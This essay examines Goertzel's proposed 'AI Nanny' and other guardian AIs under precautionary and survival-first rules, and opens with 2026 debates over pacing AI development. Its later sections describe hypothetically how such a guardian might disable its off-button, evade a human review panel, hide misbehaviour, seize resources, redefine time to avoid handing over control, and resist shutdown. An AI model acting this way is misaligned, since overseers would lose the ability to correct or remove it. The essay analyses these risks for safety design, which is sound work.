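In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower gains in AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that the July attack suggested what stronger systems might do. He did not want to stop training. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. According to The Indian Express'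 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

This is closer to Bostrom's position than it sounds. In his undiscounted model, if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent and falls by nine-tenths a year, the best delay is 1.3 or 1.7 years. The two mainly need to agree on how fast a pause makes AI safer, which neither has measured.

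President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. His objection is about who gets the technology first, which neither the precautionary nor the proactionary principle addresses. But even before the letter appeared, his government's export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model, according to Fortune.

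At the end of September, Trump and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the work. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (December 2026) says that they agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027. In November, Trump told a summit of Pacific nations that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he also said that people had to manage AI's bad elements carefully (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

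On 30 November, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model that is too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use their newest models to train later ones. Anthropic had delayed work on a new model by at least six weeks. A waiting period burdens developers much less than the strong principle does, because work resumes when the period ends even if nobody has shown that the work is safe. The power to halt a model, by contrast, would give a human agency the kind of veto that a guardian AI might have.

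On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They feared that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what people want, could be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Such a limit would be more than a delay, since no amount of safety research would remove it. The Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections had made new safety laws more likely, but in early December Trump still opposed slowing down.

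In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the probability depends on how developers build and test their systems. This is a fair criticism of any guardian that assigns one risk to "superintelligence" and then answers yes or no. Such a guardian could instead set conditions and estimate the risk under each. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can make the danger acceptably small.

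Some opponents of pacing would accept a different kind of restriction. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, argues from lost opportunities, much as More does, and asks which diseases AI has cured. But it also proposes that developers devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to users and researchers instead of to building AI that improves itself. It cites an estimate that the present share is below 40 per cent. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* might well agree with the proposal, since they too want useful AI tools without the race to superintelligence.

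### When survival first requires an act

A guardian that follows the strong principle only refuses, while one that puts survival first must sometimes order people to act. Superintelligence is the clearest example. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk.

Suppose that launching now would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a century, and that a successful launch would end it. A guardian that put survival first and planned for 10,000 years would then wait about 73 years, until the risk of launching was about one in 10,000. Bostrom's undiscounted model gives a wait of eight months. Most people alive today would die during the 73-year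 wait, but their deaths don't count under a rule that considers only extinction. If the background risk were 10 per cent a century, the guardian would wait about 29 years.

The two horizons in the table give different answers if research stops reducing the risk of launching. If that risk could never fall below 1 per cent, a guardian that always planned 50 years ahead would never launch, while one that planned 10,000 years ahead would have to. As with any technology that trades a one-off risk for a lower background risk, the benefit of launching adds up over time.

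A strong precautionary guardian would probably refuse in both cases, since a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is hard to call safe. The signatories' condition of public support would also keep the ban in place as long as most people wanted it. A guardian that put survival first would have to build the superintelligence when the date came, even if nine in ten people objected, unless their resistance made extinction more likely.

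## The rules applied to the guardian itself

Building a guardian AI may do great good or great harm, so the rules a guardian might follow also apply to the decision to build one. Suppose a committee with authority over the whole world receives plans for Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would use surveillance and robots and is designed to hand over control within 200 years. Nobody on the committee knows how likely the machine is to misinterpret its goals.

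A committee that follows the strong precautionary principle has to refuse permission to build the guardian, because the designers can't show that it is safe. Testing a small version that people can switch off would give little evidence about a large one that they can't. Bess sets a similar condition, though he doubts that people will respect it. Such machines would give their creators immense power, and he thinks history gives little reason to expect humanity to postpone them indefinitely. If he is right, the strong principle can't work without a worldwide enforcer to stop rivals from racing ahead, yet it forbids anyone to build one.

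A guardian that already existed and followed the strong precautionary principle would face the paralysis Sunstein describes, because it would have to switch itself off, but switching off may also cause harm.

The weak precautionary principle does not settle whether to delay a guardian. The committee may not delay one merely because the dangers it would prevent are uncertain, or skimp on safeguards merely because the guardian's own faults are uncertain.

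Catastrophic precaution gives reasons both for and against building a guardian. The guardian might stop an engineered plague, but by the test of Taleb and colleagues it is also a system-wide risk, since one error would affect everybody and nobody could undo it. The lexical rule of Bartha and DesRoches would settle the matter by comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without a guardian. But the committee would have to get both figures from people who already supported or opposed the project, and neither side has data.

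Under the proactionary principle, whether the guardian may be built depends on whether it counts as an innovation or a restriction. If it is an innovation, its makers may go ahead unless objectors show a significant chance of serious harm. If it is a restriction on other innovations, its supporters have to justify it. A reasonable compromise would let engineers build the guardian but require a justification for each of its vetoes. The committee would then approve only a guardian that followed the proactionary principle itself, since one that followed the strong precautionary principle would violate this requirement the first time it vetoed something without justification.

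### Goertzel's lesser evil

Goertzel does not claim that his AI nanny would be safe. He agrees with critics that the idea is odious, and says that a large part of him rebels against it. But he thinks government is odious too, and suspects that without it armed gangs would impose something worse. People in the Stone Age could do without government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. He thinks humanity has now reached the point of needing an AI nanny, as it once came to need government.

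His test is whether the nanny is better than the alternatives, so neither side has the burden of proof. He considers selective restrictions on technology, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured, but doubts that slow-moving regulators could enforce them without a nanny. He also considers the friendly superintelligence proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but thinks nobody knows how to make one. The comparison is a sensible way to choose between dangerous options, but it gives a clear answer only if the alternatives are worse, and he does not estimate how likely humanity is to destroy itself without a nanny.

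The planned handover is meant to make the arrangement tolerable. If people still don't know how to create a good singularity after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. Repeated launches could amount to the very long restraint on technology that he calls undesirable in his fifth premise. The nanny's goals also conflict. People need to do research on more intelligent machines before the handover, but the nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job. If it interpreted that goal broadly, it would block the research, leaving people no better prepared after 200 years than at the start.

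### Whether a safe nanny is easier to build

The case for a nanny also depends on its being much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon think it would not be, because a nanny would require solving nearly all the same safety problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) are less certain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe. They point out that a nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop other AIs from taking control without itself harming human interests, and that it is unclear how much easier these would be to define than the goals of an AI free to act as it liked. They conclude that the idea has promise but may not work.

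Goertzel considers the objection wholly implausible. He argues that a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through every change, which raises hard mathematical and philosophical problems. It would also be so much more intelligent than its makers that they could never be sure what it would do. By comparison, he calls the nanny "merely" a very difficult engineering project. But according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he and Pitt acknowledged in a 2012 paper that a dramatically self-improving AI might be easier to create than a constrained nanny, and that the nanny might behave unpredictably.

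Goertzel and his critics are partly talking about different problems. One is writing goals that permit the right things, and the other is keeping those goals intact as the machine becomes more intelligent. A nanny that barely improves itself avoids much of the second problem, but its makers would still have to define what counts as a threatening technology, and a mistake in that definition would affect everyone.

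Even the restriction on self-improvement may not hold. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI reluctant to improve itself quickly could create a copy without that reluctance. Goertzel answers such worries by arguing that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that a machine has no reason to abandon its goals. He also dismisses the argument that AIs will seek power, because he thinks it mainly concerns AIs competing with their equals. But the argument, as Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, does not require competition. Extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a nanny might seize more control than its makers intended without any change in its goals.

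### What people lose under a single veto

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky would have objected to a worldwide guardian even if it never misread its goals. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky distinguish two ways to deal with danger. Anticipation means preventing harm, which works only if authorities know what the harm is, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge, energy and organizational skill so that people can recover from harms nobody foresaw. They argue that anticipation often requires more knowledge than anyone can have, and that decentralized trial and error builds up the most of the resources that resilience needs.

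The Wildavskys cite as evidence the longer lives of people in rich countries. They also cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. They add that communist countries used two to four times as much energy and material per unit of output as capitalist ones, and polluted far more. This is decent evidence against central planning but weaker evidence against safety rules, because rich countries have plenty of those, and the comparison can't separate the effect of free experiment from that of good hospitals.

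A guardian would rely almost entirely on anticipation, and people might lose the ability to cope without it. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson's review in Reason of Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, quotes Wildavsky's claim that if the parts of a system never face risks, the whole cannot adapt to new dangers. Suppose a guardian stops every small outbreak of disease within hours for 150 years, and then breaks down. No living doctor would have traced an infection, and no factory would have made a vaccine in a hurry. An outbreak that would have been manageable in 2026 could then kill millions. Goertzel's nanny metaphor works against him here, because children need to have some minor accidents before they can manage without a nanny.

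Wildavsky accepted a limit to this argument. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) considers a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, so that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the summary on Contemporary Thinkers' *Searching for Safety* page, he later agreed that society should sometimes prevent large harms, though he thought resilience was usually better. His view therefore supports something like catastrophic precaution, with people left to learn from their smaller mistakes.

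David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. A guardian would ease this dilemma for other technologies, because a machine with robots everywhere could withdraw even a widely used pesticide. It could therefore permit more technologies at first, apart from those that spread by themselves, like the contagious malaria vaccine.

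The dilemma is about as bad as it can be for the guardian. Before the launch, nobody knows how it will interpret its instructions, and afterwards people can hardly correct it. Collingridge recommended decentralized decisions, flexible designs and small, low-harm errors that people can learn from quickly. Goertzel says that people should get a feel for the nanny before giving it too much power. They might begin by letting it screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would reveal some of its mistakes. But its screening work wouldn't show how it would treat people who tried to remove it from power.

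### Lasting oppression as a catastrophe

A guardian could also fail without killing anyone, by keeping people under a permanent tyranny. The weight this danger deserves depends partly on how badly the world needs a guardian.

Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* gives the best-known argument for something like a guardian. A vulnerable world is roughly one in which, at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something nearly everyone opposes, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary widely. The summary *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives his definition of devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. With 8 billion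 people, 15 per cent would be 1.2 billion deaths, far short of extinction.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which individuals could easily make nuclear weapons from common materials. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, governments might respond by banning research in nuclear physics, or by trying to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Otherwise, factions might fight nuclear wars until nobody could assemble another bomb. Bostrom concludes that stabilizing such a world would require far more preventive policing and global governance, both of which Goertzel's nanny would supply.

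Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he does not mainly try to show that the hypothesis is true. A reply to the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as saying that the reason for surveillance and global governance is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also discusses the drawbacks of these measures. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance.

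The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes might do more harm than the catastrophes themselves, because it could lead to totalitarianism. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

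Caplan's explanation of why such regimes have been short-lived is more useful than the figure. According to Econlib (2005), totalitarian states need successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to those countries to avoid falling behind, and the exposure demoralizes the leaders. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government. A guardian AI could bring both, since it would not age or need an heir, and no freer country would remain for anyone to envy. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limited government, adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away.

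The overview *Stable totalitarianism* rates the risk lower, because the path to such a regime involves several unlikely steps. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then make its rule permanent. This argument is a fair reply to Caplan's general forecast, but it is much weaker for a world with a guardian, because the guardian's builders would already have taken the first step. A tyrant would only have to capture the guardian, and a mistake in its goals might have the same effect without a tyrant.

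Whether a survival-weighted objective favours building the guardian then depends on what it counts. Suppose the chances over the next few centuries are as follows, with invented figures:

| | Without a guardian | With a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 1% |
| Permanent oppression | 1% | 10% |

An objective that counts only extinction requires people to build the guardian, because doing so lowers the risk of extinction from 3 to 1 per cent. Maxipok also counts permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, so the total risk rises from 4 to 11 per cent and people should not build the guardian. More generally, the guardian is worth building only if permanent oppression is less than about two-ninths as bad as extinction.

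The human-power objective can fall on either side of that line, depending on how harsh the oppression is. If people normally have 10 bits of power, the dead have zero, and all three parameters are 1, oppression that leaves everyone with 1 bit counts as about half as bad as extinction, and the objective rejects the guardian. Oppression that leaves everyone with 3 bits counts as about an eighth as bad, and the objective accepts the guardian. Some people would reject both answers. The Wildavskys call it a sign of fanaticism to subordinate every other value to one, and remark that Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who demanded liberty or death, would not thank anyone for protecting his life at the expense of his liberty.

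### Expiry, override and handover

If people build a guardian anyway, they can try to keep some means of correcting it. Because the guardian would be stronger than they are, these means work only if it cooperates. A guardian that puts survival first has a reason to resist anything it expects to raise the risk of extinction, even slightly. One with a fixed penalty on extinction would accept a small increase in that risk in return for enough extra human power.

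Designers could make every ban expire after, say, ten years and require a review before renewal, much like More's trigger for review. If the guardian carries out the review, it has no reason to resist, but it will usually reach the same answer from the same evidence. A panel of people could correct more of its mistakes if each ban lapsed unless they renewed it. But a survival-first guardian would then have a reason to evade the panel whenever it thought a ban was necessary. It could, for instance, replace an expiring ban on contagious vaccines with a new ban on the equipment for making them. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI might treat programmed restrictions as problems to solve in pursuing its goals.

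Reversible bans would reduce the harm from mistakes that the review missed. The guardian could mothball a reactor instead of demolishing it, and keep samples of a banned vaccine in a sealed store. But if the samples could cause a pandemic, a survival-first guardian would destroy them because they might leak, unless it thought they might help against something worse. It would have much less reason to destroy the seeds of a banned crop.

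An override, which would let people reverse a decision or switch the guardian off, creates a sharper conflict. People are most likely to use it when they think an activity is safer than the guardian does, and in those cases the guardian would estimate that obeying them raises the risk. Heitzig and Potham's system would usually disable a button that would destroy it, and a survival-first guardian would probably do the same unless it expected people to protect themselves better without it.

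Sotala and Yampolskiy survey some ways to remove this incentive. One is to try to make the AI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware. If the guardian expected the same score whether or not people pressed the button, it would gain nothing by disabling the button. It would also gain nothing by keeping the button working, so it might cut the wires during some other repair.

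Another idea is to give the AI goals that are easy to satisfy, so it has little to gain from fighting people. A guardian could receive its full reward whenever the chance of extinction stayed below a limit (a chance constraint). It would then have no reason to stop people from using the override unless they pushed the risk above the limit. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note that if the reward depends on people's approval, the AI may have an incentive to hide its misbehaviour.

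An override also gives power to whoever holds it. When critics suggested that the nanny's builders might secretly make it obey only them, Goertzel answered that people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password. That threat might deter the builders, but if the torture worked, the captors would control the nanny. He also argued, more convincingly, that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely.

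People might also stop using the override. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a worry about APACHE, a computer system that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, following its recommendations may become routine and challenging them may become difficult. Officials also have a reason to go along, because nobody blames them for following the procedure. After 50 quiet years, few would want to risk being blamed for overruling the guardian just before a disaster.

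A handover is permanent, so a successful guardian may have a strong reason to resist it. Suppose the guardian has reduced the background risk of extinction to 0.01 per cent a century. Its successor would end that risk but has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone when it takes over. The handover then improves humanity's chance of survival only over periods longer than about 20,000 years, so a survival-first guardian that planned 10,000 years ahead would refuse it. A less protective guardian with the same planning horizon, which had left a background risk of 0.1 per cent a century, would accept the handover because it would improve the chance of survival after about 2,000 years.

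Goertzel's design avoids this by making the handover a goal in its own right. This works only if the handover does not rank below survival, because under lexical priority a lower-ranked goal can only break ties. Designers who wanted the guardian to leave on time would therefore have to accept the 2 per cent risk for the sake of human control.

Designers would also have to choose whether the guardian leaves on a set date or when a condition is met. A guardian could always judge that a condition such as "people know how to build a safe superintelligence" had not been met, while a date leaves it less room for interpretation. Even a date depends on how the machine measures time. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom about an AI that may painlessly kill somebody who would die within a microsecond anyway, and so must not be able to redefine millennia as seconds.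 Similarly, a guardian that could redefine a year could stay indefinitely. Designers might instead make it run on fuel that only people could supply, but a survival-first guardian would then have a reason to secure its own supply well before the date.
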